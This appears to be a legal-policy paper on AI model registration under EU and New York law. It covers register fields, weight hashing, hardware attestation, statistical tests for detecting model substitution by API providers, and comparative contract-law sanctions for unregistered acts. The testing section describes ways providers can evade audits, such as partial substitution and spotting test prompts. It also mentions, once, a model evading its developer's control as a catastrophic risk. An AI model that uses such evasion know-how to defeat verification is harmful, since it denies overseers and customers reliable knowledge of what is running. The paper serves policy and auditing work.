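A rejected job applicant could learn from the EU register what a ranking program is for and whether the provider has withdrawn it, so the register offers more than McKernon and colleagues suggest by calling it primarily a contact directory.

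New York's form is most detailed about ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only holders of 50% or more. A developer that goes public will therefore tell the state much less about who owns it. The three contacts handle government inquiries and do not appear on the public list, so an injured customer cannot use the list to find an address for court papers.

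The 2024 proposal asks for far more information about the model, within limits. Developers would report size and compute to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. They would choose types of data from a list, such as text or genetic sequences, but would not have to reveal sources or copyright status. McKernon and colleagues expected companies to resist revealing those fiercely. Developers would have to register any model that is trained with at least 10^26 operations, is trained on at least 10^14 tokens (word fragments), or has at least 10^12 parameters active in use. The compute threshold falls to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons.

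None of the four requires a fingerprint of the weights, so an inspector with a model file could not use any of these filings to check whether the file was the registered model.

### A sample record

The record below is invented. It combines a version entry with the linked entry for the manufacturer's purchasing system.

| Field | Example | Legal question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | FM-2027-0412-3 | Which entry does a contract or court claim refer to? |
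| Responsible legal person | Provider: Example Models, Inc. Deployer: Example Circuits, LLC | Whom can a claimant sue? |
| Address for service | A registered agent in Albany, New York, for each company | Where can the claimant deliver court papers? |
| Version and parent | Version 3, fine-tuned from version 2 | Does a ban on version 2 extend to this model? |
| Hash of the weights | A SHA-256 string beginning 9f2c41 | Is this the model the provider registered? |
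| Configuration | Reasoning on or off; 16-bit or 8-bit weights; purchasing tool | Did someone change the system without changing its weights? |
| Evaluations | Tests for cyber misuse, February 2027; hash of the report | What did the provider know before release? |
| Permitted uses | Orders for components up to $50,000 | Did the order fall within the filed uses? |
| Status | Active; suspended 4–9 May 2027 | Was the registration in force when the parties contracted? |
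| Dates | Filed 20 February, effective 1 March, review due 1 September | Was the filing late, and which rules applied? |
| Signature | A company officer and the registrar | Can the company deny that it made the filing? |

The status field must record past statuses and the dates they changed. If the manufacturer ordered its circuit boards on 6 May and a court looked up the system in October, an entry that showed only "active" could mislead the judge about the system's status on the day of the order. The "permitted uses" field needs a warning that an order above the filed limit may still bind the manufacturer. Whether a $60,000 order, which would exceed that limit, is binding depends on contract and agency law, and on whether the supplier knew of the limit.

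The configuration field comes from Lu and colleagues, who treat a provider's claim as a model together with a list of permitted ways of running it. Without that list, an inspector cannot tell a forbidden change from a permitted one.

### Checking the weights and the hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one weight changes it. An inspector who has the model file needs only to compute its hash and compare it with the one in the register entry.

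However, providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and the quantised copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025) deals with this by quantising the model inside protected hardware and publishing both hashes, with signed evidence that one copy came from the other. The same method can link a test result to the hash of the model that produced it, which would make the evaluations field much harder to fake.

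Customers never see the model file because the model runs on the provider's computers, but hardware attestation gives them indirect evidence of which software is running. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and a hash of the software it started, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved list. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

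A report like this covers only one machine, so a provider could answer the customer's real requests from another. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) solves this problem with a signature that ties an answer to the model's hash, the input and the system prompt. If the manufacturer's system sent such a signature with its order, the supplier could later show a court which model wrote the order.

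Protection slows a model modestly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by less than 3%, though the first word took 16% longer to arrive. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead near zero for a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing very large models also takes computation, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes doing it on the same chips that run the model, which avoids moving the weights.

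Attestation shifts trust from the provider to the chip manufacturer, and it fails if the protected hardware has a flaw or the approved list is out of date. It also needs the provider's cooperation, which Cai and colleagues consider the main obstacle. A registration law could require that cooperation, and the registrar could maintain the approved list.

### Testing the answers

An authority without access to the hardware has to identify a model from its answers. Asking the model its name is close to useless. When Cai and colleagues instructed other models to say they were Llama, this check became far less accurate for every model they tried. Looking for an exact match with a known copy's answers also fails. Even with random sampling switched off, answers from commercial services never fully matched those from the researchers' own copy of the same model across 100 questions.

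Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers. In their main experiment, the auditor sends 25 text fragments from Wikipedia to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and asks each to continue every fragment about ten times. A similarity score k counts the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment have the same token. The test then computes

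MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and E is the average. If both sides run the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the two collections as within them, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a gap chance alone produces, the auditor can shuffle the two collections together many times and recompute it. A gap larger than 95% of these counts as a failure, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

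At that setting the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%, though it was much weaker at detecting 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 services that sold access to Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure showed that the answers differed from Meta's model, which could result from compression or a software error as well as fraud. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

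A provider can defeat the test by substituting another model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues answered 20% of requests with a quantised model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a provider could not spot the audit and switch to the genuine model. That test, too, needs a fully accessible copy of the model for comparison.

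Honest providers create the opposite problem because they run the same model in different ways. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated both tests to tolerate this variety, and with 200 requests neither could detect a provider that swapped models 10% of the time. Their own test assumes that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model leaves a few odd ones. For each answer, it calculates how surprising the words are under the registered model, subtracts the surprise that model would normally produce, and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, until these scores balance out across the batch, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

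*API-TAIL* raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 ordinary honest services. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On longer answers, it almost never detected one supplier's copy of the previous Qwen release, even when that copy answered a quarter of the requests. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models unless the developer cooperates.

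Results from Lu and colleagues are good evidence for putting configurations in the register. They tested each permitted configuration separately and rejected a provider's claim only if no single configuration explained all the evidence. For services that claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B, comparing only with the default configuration falsely accused honest providers in 68.6% of audits. Comparing with all nine permitted configurations reduced this to 1.4%. More test data made the default-only comparison worse, because it detected harmless differences more reliably.

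Across 18 combinations of model, software and task, the method detected 97% of substitutes on average at a 1% false-alarm rate. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The method often missed models made by blending the registered weights with those of a close relative. It was also much weaker when a provider recognised the special test questions. When the provider had the genuine model answer half of them, detection of a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%.

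Other recent methods performed well in their inventors' experiments. With 250 requests, the test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguished all 240 pairings of 16 models, but only where one model completely replaced another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from patterns in one-word answers, such as the number a model gives most often when asked for a random one. *AgentProv* (2026) checks a claim about which model an agent uses by examining which tools the agent chooses, and it rejected the false claim in all 630 pairs of models. However, Lu and colleagues' reimplementation of AgentProv wrongly flagged 20% of honest services, even in the default configuration. An authority should therefore seek error rates measured by someone other than a test's inventor.

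Even a good test produces many wrong accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose an authority tests all 20,000 deployments from the earlier example, and providers are cheating on 200 of them. A test with 97% detection and a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 194 deployments and wrongly flag 198. A failed test is therefore weak grounds for cancelling contracts, though it does justify inspecting the provider's servers.

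For closed models, Lu and colleagues' method takes its reference answers from the developer's own service. This can expose a reseller who passes off a cheap model as Claude Opus 5.5, but not a switch by Anthropic itself, because the reference answers would change too. To detect such a switch, the registrar could collect and store reference answers from the model in every permitted configuration on the day of registration. It would also need to keep some of the questions secret. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a trusted auditor holds secret material for checking a service from its visible output.

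These tests describe a service only as it was during the audit. To identify the model that placed a particular order last May, a court would need a signed answer or the provider's logs.

### Public fields, confidential fields and theft

McKernon and colleagues propose keeping nearly all registry information confidential at first. The public could look up whether a model's developer had registered it, and developers could display a digital certificate, much as secure websites do. If registration affected contracts, people dealing with a system would also need to know the responsible company, the address for service, the permitted uses, and the status with its full history.

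The hash can also be public, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The model's size, training compute and architecture should stay confidential because they help competitors. Detailed results of dangerous-capability tests should also stay confidential, because they could show a criminal what the model is good for, but the public entry can still list who ran the tests and when. Configurations should be partly public. Buyers need to know whether a system can make payments, but the full system prompt may be a trade secret that only the authority's inspectors need to see.

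A register would be an attractive target because it would hold every leading developer's security arrangements and test results in one place. In 2015, hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Because of this risk, McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting the locations of data centres or detailed lists of hardware. The registrar could go further and store only a hash of each evaluation report, while the developer kept the report itself. Officials who later asked for the report could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it, and a thief would get only the hash. This works only if the developer keeps the report, so the law would have to penalise its loss.

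An intruder who altered entries could do more damage than one who copied them. If registration determined whether contracts were valid, changing a provider's status from "active" to "suspended" could cast doubt on the validity of thousands of orders. The registrar should sign each entry and regularly deposit dated copies with a separate body, so that a court could establish what the entry contained on the day an order was placed.

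## How existing law withholds effect from unregistered acts

A contract formed by a computer is generally as binding as one formed by a person, provided the computer acts on a person's behalf. A legislature that cancelled the manufacturer's order because its AI model was unregistered would be making an exception to this settled rule.

### Contracts made by machines

The U.S. federal rule comes from the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Section 7001(h) prevents courts from denying a contract legal effect "solely because" an electronic agent took part in forming it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so the term covers old stock-control programs as well as AI agents.

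The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the states, is more explicit. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, that state's version of section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal rule therefore matters more in New York.

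E-SIGN leaves it to other law to decide whose act an electronic order was. Under the uniform Act, an order belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and a supplier may prove this with any kind of evidence, such as a password or a signing key. An order from a computer that a company programmed to restock counts as the company's own, but an order from a thief who has hijacked the company's agent normally does not. A register entry linking an agent to a company would be useful evidence of whose act an order was, even in a country where registration had no other effect on contracts.

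The international counterpart is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (full text in UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a country enacts it. A separate model law on digital trade should help Commonwealth countries do so, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged on the "sole ground" that no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed by the procedure the parties agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who used the system to carry out that action. The guide suggests identifying that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

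This link holds even when the output is surprising. But under an optional article, the supplier could not rely on an order if the manufacturer had no reason to expect it and the supplier knew or should have known this. This rule might cover an order for a hundred years' supply of connectors.

### Room for a registration condition

These laws are compatible with a registration condition. A court that refused to enforce an unregistered agent's order would rely on the missing registration, not solely on the use of a machine. E-SIGN also leaves in place legal requirements about people's rights and obligations, except those that demand paper, writing or a signature. The UNCITRAL text does not override any rule on how people design, operate or use automated systems. Its Article 9 preserves laws that penalise a failure to disclose information about a system, a description that fits a registration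 duty well.

A party who wanted the order upheld could still argue that the condition in effect discriminates against machine-made contracts. The argument has some force, because the model law's guide warns against "dual regimes" that set different requirements for contracts depending on whether a human took part. If an American court accepted the argument, a state would have to satisfy section 7002 of E-SIGN. That section lets a state that has not simply adopted the uniform Act set alternative requirements for electronic contracts only if its law is consistent with E-SIGN, expressly refers to it, and does not favour a specific technology for creating or authenticating records.

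E-SIGN's ban on favouring a technology could defeat a statute that recognised only orders signed inside one manufacturer's protected chips. A careful legislature would cite E-SIGN and accept any reliable proof of which model placed the order. The ban does not apply to a state's own purchasing, so New York could require a particular kind of signature when an AI agent sells something to a state agency.

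### An order worth €2 million

Legislatures have withheld effect from unregistered or unlicensed acts in very different ways, which an example can illustrate. Suppose the manufacturer's agent, running on an unregistered model, orders parts for €2 million. The supplier delivers half of them and the manufacturer pays €1 million. The market price then falls by 20%. The manufacturer has agreed to pay €1 million for the remaining parts but could now buy them elsewhere for €800,000, so it would gain €200,000 by escaping the rest of the order.

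Suppose also that a new statute requires businesses to contract only through registered models. The manufacturer is then in default, while the supplier has done nothing wrong.

### Unenforceable by the party in default

Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* prohibits anyone from carrying on regulated financial business without authorisation or an exemption. Authorisation is a licence, since the regulator may refuse it, but the sanction would work equally well for a register. Section 26 makes an agreement that an unauthorised firm enters in the course of that business "unenforceable against the other party". The customer may either hold the firm to the agreement or recover any money or property handed over, with compensation for the loss from parting with it. A customer who chooses recovery must return whatever the firm provided. Under section 28(9), the breach does not otherwise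 make the agreement illegal or invalid.

Under a rule like this, the manufacturer could not demand the remaining parts, but the supplier could still insist on delivering them at the agreed price, so the manufacturer would gain nothing from the fall in the market price.

The supplier would benefit if prices rose by 20% instead. It could return the €1 million, take back delivered parts now worth €1.2 million, and sell the undelivered half for €200,000 more than the manufacturer had agreed to pay. Its total gain would be €400,000. If the manufacturer had already sold the delivered parts, section 28(8) would substitute their value at the time of delivery, and the supplier's gain would fall to €200,000. A rule that protects the innocent party therefore also lets it profit from favourable changes in the market price at no added risk.

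Courts can prevent that under section 28(3), which allows a judge to enforce the agreement where this is "just and equitable". The judge must consider whether the firm reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. A manufacturer would have a good case if it had checked the register and found a forged entry, but a poor one if it had never checked.

The same Act also covers a breach by someone outside the contract. Under section 27, an authorised firm that makes an agreement because of something an unauthorised third party said or did in the course of regulated business cannot enforce it against the customer unless a court permits. This applies even though the firm broke no rule by making the agreement.

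The Court of Appeal's decision in *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions LLP* (2021) shows how severe the loss of legal effect can be. Russell Adams, a lorry driver, had a pension worth about £52,000. CLP, an unauthorised broker based in Spain, persuaded him to move it to Carey, an authorised pension company, and invest the money in leases of storage units in Blackburn. The units earned almost nothing. Adams had signed forms saying he understood the risk and was receiving no inducement, although CLP paid him £4,000.

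The court accepted that Carey had not known CLP was breaking the law, but still found the agreement unenforceable and refused to make an exception. Parliament had designed section 27 to place the risk of using unregulated introducers on firms like Carey, whether or not they knew of a breach. Carey also had reason to be suspicious. About 580 of its clients had bought storage units within six months, and it was "hard to suppose" that so many people had chosen Blackburn storage spontaneously. In May 2012 Carey discovered a regulator's warning about one of the people running CLP and ended the relationship, but it let Adams's investment go ahead that July. A later ruling awarded him compensation without deducting the units' remaining value, according to Guildhall Chambers' *Hand Down of Supplemental Judgment 30 July 2021* (2021).

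In the parts order, the manufacturer would be in Carey's position and the developer that never registered its model would be in CLP's. A section 27 rule could stop the manufacturer from enforcing its order because the developer had not made a filing that only the developer could make. The comparison is imperfect because the Court of Appeal relied heavily on the need to protect consumers, and a parts supplier is a business. A court might be much more willing to let one company enforce an order against another.

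Parliament has since softened the rule for consumer credit. A lender now loses its rights under section 27 only if it knew beforehand that the third party was involved in the loan. The Financial Conduct Authority, rather than a court, can also validate agreements, including a whole class of them in one notice. According to the law firm Chubb Bulleid, it did so for a bank whose loans, with about £47 million payable, had come through an unauthorised broker. Lawyers for 45 borrowers challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal.

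An AI register would need a similar power. If a developer's registration lapsed for five days, the validity of thousands of its customers' orders could be in doubt, and it would be impractical for courts to validate them one at a time.

### Voidable by the innocent party

US securities law lets the innocent party decide whether to keep a contract with a broker who failed to register as required. Such a contract violates the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and section 29(b) describes contracts that violate the Act as void as regards the violator's rights. In *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), the Supreme Court read this as making the contract voidable by the innocent party, since automatic invalidity could hurt the people the Act protects.

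Federal courts usually require a claimant to show that the contract involved a prohibited transaction, that the claimant contracted with the violator, and that the Act was meant to protect people in the claimant's position. In *Regional Properties v. Financial and Real Estate Consulting* (1982), a federal appeals court applied these requirements to a suit by property developers against a firm that had sold partnership interests for them without registering as a broker.

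In the parts order, this rule would let the supplier cancel, but not the manufacturer. With prices down 20%, the supplier would keep the contract and collect its money. If prices rose, it could cancel, and each side would return what it had received. This is close to the British result, except that the supplier would have to act reasonably promptly. Cancellation is an equitable remedy, and a court can refuse it to a party that knew about the breach and waited to see how the market moved.

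The requirement of a direct contract would usefully limit which contracts a breach of an AI registration rule could undo. If only the developer had broken the rule, the manufacturer might cancel its subscription to the model, which is a contract with the developer, but the parts order would survive because the developer was not a party to it.

### Void against creditors

In the United Kingdom, a company that borrows against its property must generally have the loan's security registered. The borrower, the lender or anyone else with an interest in the security has 21 days to send the details to the companies registry. Under section 859H of the Companies Act 2006, missing the deadline makes the security void against a liquidator, an administrator and the company's other creditors. The company still owes the debt and must repay all of it immediately. A court may extend the deadline if, for example,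 the failure to register was accidental.

This scheme relies entirely on invalidity for enforcement. Missing the deadline has not been a crime since 2013, but lenders still file because an unregistered security is worthless if the borrower becomes insolvent. They can also file without relying on the borrower, whereas a parts supplier could not file a description of somebody else's AI model.

Section 859H would not affect the order, so the manufacturer would still owe €1 million for the remaining parts. For a case where the section would apply, suppose the supplier had delivered the first half on credit and the manufacturer's agent had granted it security over the manufacturer's stock. If nobody registered the security and the manufacturer became insolvent, the supplier would share what was left with the ordinary creditors. If they were paid ten cents on the euro, the supplier would receive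 €100,000 of its €1 million.

The rule makes sense for lending because other lenders need to know whether a company has already pledged its assets. They have much less need to know which AI model ordered the company's connectors.

### No access to court until registration

Section 1312 of New York's Business Corporation Law applies to companies from other states and countries that do business in New York without authority. Such a company may not bring a case in the state's courts until it obtains authority and pays the fees, taxes and penalties it owes. The section also preserves the validity of the company's contracts, the other party's right to sue, and the company's right to defend itself. (The US Constitution limits how far a state can close its courts to companies engaged in interstate trade.)

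Under this rule, the supplier could sue for the price of the remaining parts, while the manufacturer could only defend. Again, the manufacturer would gain nothing from the fall in prices. If prices rose and the supplier refused to deliver, the manufacturer would have to register its system and pay what it owed before it could sue. New York courts generally let a company correct its registration during a case, so the manufacturer would not lose its claim through an oversight.

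Denying unregistered parties access to the courts is the mildest of the sanctions. It is weak because it affects only a party that needs a court. A manufacturer that pays in advance and receives its parts may never notice that it cannot sue.

### No payment for work done

Section 7031 of California's Business and Professions Code bars a building contractor from suing for payment unless it held the right licence throughout the job. The customer may also recover everything already paid, with no deduction for the value of the work. In *Hydrotech Systems v. Oasis Waterpark* (1991), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim from an unlicensed firm that had installed equipment for a wave pool, even though the firm alleged that its customer had promised payment without intending to pay. A narrow exception covers contractors that previously held a licence, acted reasonably to keep it, and corrected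 the lapse promptly.

Because section 7031 punishes the party seeking payment, it would not affect a manufacturer that had only bought parts. The danger arises when the seller uses the unregistered model. If the supplier's sales agent had been unregistered, the manufacturer could keep the delivered parts, recover its €1 million and refuse the rest, which would save it another €200,000. It would be €1.2 million better off because the agent was not registered.

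California's licence requirement is meant to keep incompetent and dishonest builders away from customers, which gives the state a reason to make working without a licence ruinous. A register with no test of quality protects customers less, so the same penalty would be much harder to justify.

### Nullity of a public decision

The existing rule closest to one about AI is French, although it concerns what an official decision must contain. Article 47 of France's 1978 data protection law limits fully automated decisions. A public authority may make some individual decisions this way, such as refusing a benefit, but each must include an explicit notice that an algorithm was used. The notice states the purpose of the processing and the recipient's right to obtain the algorithm's rules and main features. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been null.

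In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, added that authorities could not base such decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without human control and validation.

A citizen who reads the letter can see whether the notice is missing. An equivalent rule for contracts could require an AI agent to print its registration number on every order. The supplier would then see immediately if the number was missing, but would still have to check whether it was genuine.

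Article 47 protects people from the state, and a private parts order falls outside it. If a legislature borrowed the word "null" for contracts without restricting who could invoke it, the manufacturer could gain €400,000 from its own default. It would gain €200,000 by escaping the undelivered half of the order. It would gain another €200,000 when the parties unwound the first half, because it would return parts now worth €800,000 and get back the €1 million it paid. Under French contract law, this second gain would be the same even if the manufacturer had already used the parts, because article 1352 of the Civil Code requires a party that cannot return property to pay its value on the day of restitution.

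French law addresses this problem through relative nullity, which only the party the rule protects may invoke. A drafter who wanted to use nullity for unregistered AI systems would need to choose this form.

The table compares the results when market prices move by 20%. "Up to" reflects the possible return of the delivered parts.

| Form of lost effect | Who can escape the order | Manufacturer's gain if prices fall | Supplier's gain if prices rise |
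|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforceable by the manufacturer | Supplier, unless a court upholds the order | None | Up to €400,000 |
| Voidable by the supplier | Supplier | None | Up to €400,000 |
| Void against creditors | Neither | None | None |
| No access to court until registration | Neither | None | None, if the manufacturer registers and sues |
| No payment, where the supplier's own agent is unregistered | Manufacturer | €1.2 million | None |
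| Null, with either side free to invoke it | Either | Up to €400,000 | Up to €400,000 |

### When the statute does not mention contracts

Many registration laws impose a duty and a fine without mentioning contracts, so courts have to decide how failing to register affects them. American judges often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law. Section 181 covers people who are prohibited from doing an act because they lack a licence or registration. A promise to pay them for the act is unenforceable if the requirement has a regulatory purpose, rather than merely raising revenue, and the public policy behind it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing the promise.

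The word "clearly" favours enforcement, and New York's highest court has also tended towards it. In *Rosasco Creameries v. Cohen* (1937), it let an unlicensed milk dealer sue for payment for milk it had delivered. The licensing statute did not bar the claim, and letting the buyer keep the milk without paying would have been out of proportion to the offence. In *Benjamin v. Koeppel* (1995), the court let a lawyer collect a referral fee even though he had not kept up the registration that New York lawyers must renew every two years. He was already qualified to practise, and the registration did not test his competence.

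Section 134 of the German Civil Code makes a transaction that violates a statutory prohibition void, unless the statute leads to a different conclusion. Courts apply this exception broadly. When a prohibition binds only one party, they usually uphold the contract unless the law's purpose requires otherwise. In 1983 the Federal Court of Justice upheld a contract with a tradesman who was missing from the register of craft businesses, because the customer had not known he was unregistered. Invalidity would have deprived the customer of the right to have bad work repaired.

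English courts apply a broader test when a claim involves illegal conduct. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never arrived, Mirza placed no bets, and the Supreme Court ordered him to return the money. The majority considered the purpose of the law that the parties had broken, any other public policies at stake, and whether refusing the claim would be a proportionate response. Judges can also consider how serious and deliberate the breach was, and whether one side was much more to blame. Where a statute sets the consequence itself, as the financial services law does, the court applies the statute instead of this test.

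All three approaches would probably hold the manufacturer to its €2 million order. The Restatement rule restricts claims by the party that broke the registration requirement, but here the innocent supplier is claiming payment. A German court would see that only the manufacturer broke the requirement and that the supplier did not know. An English judge would struggle to explain how saving the manufacturer €200,000 after its own breach would encourage registration.

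The manufacturer's own claim is a harder case. If prices rose and it sued for the remaining parts, its default would count against it, especially if it had chosen an unregistered model to avoid scrutiny. It would be unlikely to lose the contract over an honest oversight, given how the New York court treated the milk dealer and the lawyer.

### Applying the tests to New York's section 1428

Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, contains a prohibition and a daily penalty but nothing about contracts.

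An unregistered developer that sells a subscription to its model breaks the prohibition, because the New York State Senate's text of the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. Section 181 of the Restatement could therefore apply to the customer's promise to pay. The registration requirement also has a regulatory purpose, although it helps fund the office.

The balance still favours the developer. Suppose it files 30 days late and a customer refuses to pay a $5 million annual subscription. The daily penalties would come to at most $30,000, so losing the subscription would cost the developer more than 160 times as much. The filing, like the lawyers' registration in *Benjamin v. Koeppel*, must be renewed every two years and does not test quality. A customer who had used the model all year would probably have to pay. The customer's case would be better if the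 developer had concealed its ownership or refused for years to file, because the breach of the disclosure rule would then be deliberate.

The other contract is the manufacturer's order for parts. The manufacturer has no duty to file, even if it uses the model through an API (a connection that lets one firm's software use another's), as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Section 181 therefore does not apply, because the law did not prohibit either party from making the order.

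A manufacturer trying to save €200,000 would have only a weak argument that the daily penalty clause made its own use of the model unlawful. The clause applies to "any person" who operates a model without a current filing, but it sets the penalty by the number of days an entity fails to file a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers. Even if a judge accepted the argument, the manufacturer would be relying on its own breach to escape a contract with a supplier that had done nothing wrong, and New York courts would be unlikely to reward that.

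## Whether withholding legal effect would work for AI

Under New York's current law, an unregistered developer could probably still collect most of its bills. A legislature could change that by making registration a condition of legal effect. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. AI providers depend on contracts that courts will enforce.
2. The loss would fall on the party that was able to register.
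3. Other people can find out who has registered.
4. The law can protect innocent parties.
5. Firms respond more to the threat of losing contracts than to a fine.

If all five premises hold, the rule would lead more providers to register than a fine would, without harming anyone blameless. Each premise holds for only some contracts, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how the legislature words it.

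### Premise 1: providers depend on enforceable contracts

Suppose a hospital group signs a three-year, $30 million contract for an AI model and stops paying in the second year. The provider's last resort is to sue. If it can't, it will receive only what the hospitals choose to pay for the rest of the contract.

Many AI providers never need to sue for payment, because their customers pay in advance. A monthly subscriber pays by card, and if the payment fails, the provider switches off the account. A rule that only barred providers from enforcing their contracts in court would hardly affect these services.

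The rule could cover prepayments if customers could also cancel and reclaim the unused part. A company that paid $120,000 for a year and cancelled after three months would get back $90,000. Providers also use their contracts to limit their liability. If a model corrupted a client's records and caused $4 million of damage, a clause capping liability at one year's fees would limit the client's recovery to $120,000. A provider that could not enforce its contract would lose that cap, whether or not the client had prepaid.

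The threat of losing sales would not work on a developer whose model is used only by its own staff, though New York still requires that developer to register. Cancelling its leases and employment contracts instead would mostly hurt landlords and staff.

A model can do some of the worst harm without entering into a contract. The RAISE Act is mainly about catastrophic risk, which the New York State Senate's text defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Withholding legal effect would not stop a cyberattack from shutting down a power station. At most, the threat of lost contracts can get the developer's details onto the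 register beforehand, so that officials know whom to call. Stopping the attack takes other powers, such as ordering a model off the market.

### Premise 2: the loss falls on the party able to register

This is true of a subscription, where the developer that should have filed loses its right to the fee. It is usually false of the contracts that customers make by using the model. In the parts example, the manufacturer could lose its order because the developer failed to file. The developer would lose nothing, since it is not a party to the order and has already collected its fee for the model's work.

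Defenders of a broad rule could answer that it would put indirect pressure on developers, because manufacturers would insist on registered models. Britain's Parliament reasoned in roughly this way when it made pension companies bear the risk of dealing with unauthorised brokers. But a pension company knows which broker sent the client, while a manufacturer may not know which models its software uses. It may buy purchasing software from one firm, which rents a model through a second, which sends some requests to a model from a third. Large buyers could demand a guarantee that every model in the chain is registered, but a small workshop would have to accept the standard terms even if they included no such guarantee.

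A better reply is to give up that indirect pressure and apply the rule only where the company that failed to register is a party to the contract. The rule would still cover the developer's own sales. If the legislature later required manufacturers to register their purchasing systems, the rule could also fairly apply to orders from a manufacturer that failed to do so.

### Premise 3: others can find out who has registered

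A customer can find a registered developer on New York's public list in minutes, but a missing entry is harder to interpret. The developer may have broken the law, or it may have had no duty to file because its revenue last year was below the $500 million threshold or because it trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many private companies publish neither figure. A customer could refuse to pay an apparently unregistered developer, go to court, and only then learn that the developer did not have to register.

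Lawmakers can deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the provider, which knows its own revenue and training compute. A provider suing for its fee would have to show that it was registered or exempt. The register could also list companies that have declared themselves exempt, with a penalty for false declarations. Customers could then rely on the rule in a dispute even if they had not checked the register before signing.

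### Premise 4: the law can protect innocent parties

Once a missing entry can defeat a contract, people will look for one when they want to get out of a deal. A company might agree to pay $5 million a year for a model, find a cheaper one after two months, and only then notice that the developer filed late. It could use the late filing to escape the contract, even though its real objection is to the price.

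If only the customer can invoke the failure to register, as under French relative nullity, the developer cannot use its own failure to escape a bad bargain. Customers could still be opportunistic, but that is tolerable up to a point because their self-interest makes the rule work without a large staff of inspectors. Their gain should be limited, since a customer that used a model for eleven registered months and one unregistered month has no good claim to a free year.

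A badly drafted rule could also leave an unregistered provider better off than a registered one. Suppose the contract obliges the provider to pay $2 million if it leaks the customer's data. If the whole contract is void, the customer loses that promise and has to sue in negligence, where courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss. The rule should therefore remove only the provider's rights and preserve every claim against the provider, including claims by injured bystanders who had no contract.

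A drafter could copy section 1424 of the RAISE Act, which preserves duties and remedies under other law. Section 1427 lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. An unregistered developer should keep that defence, because failure to register is not evidence of who caused the harm.

### Premise 5: losing contracts moves firms more than a fine

New York charges $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file, or $365,000 for a full year. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.073% of annual revenue, or about six and a half hours' worth.

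If the company could not enforce any of its customer contracts, the full $500 million would be at risk, almost 1,400 times the annual charge. That comparison overstates the rule's effect, because most customers would keep paying to keep the service. The loss depends on how many would refuse to pay, which nobody knows. The table shows the loss for several possible shares of customers. It also includes the $1 million a day that the pending RAISE Act 2.0 would allow for a first violation, if the act covered a missing statement.

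| Consequence of a year without filing | Cost at $500 million revenue | Multiple of today's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Today's daily charge | $365,000 | 1 |
| Customers withhold 0.5% of revenue | $2.5 million | 7 |
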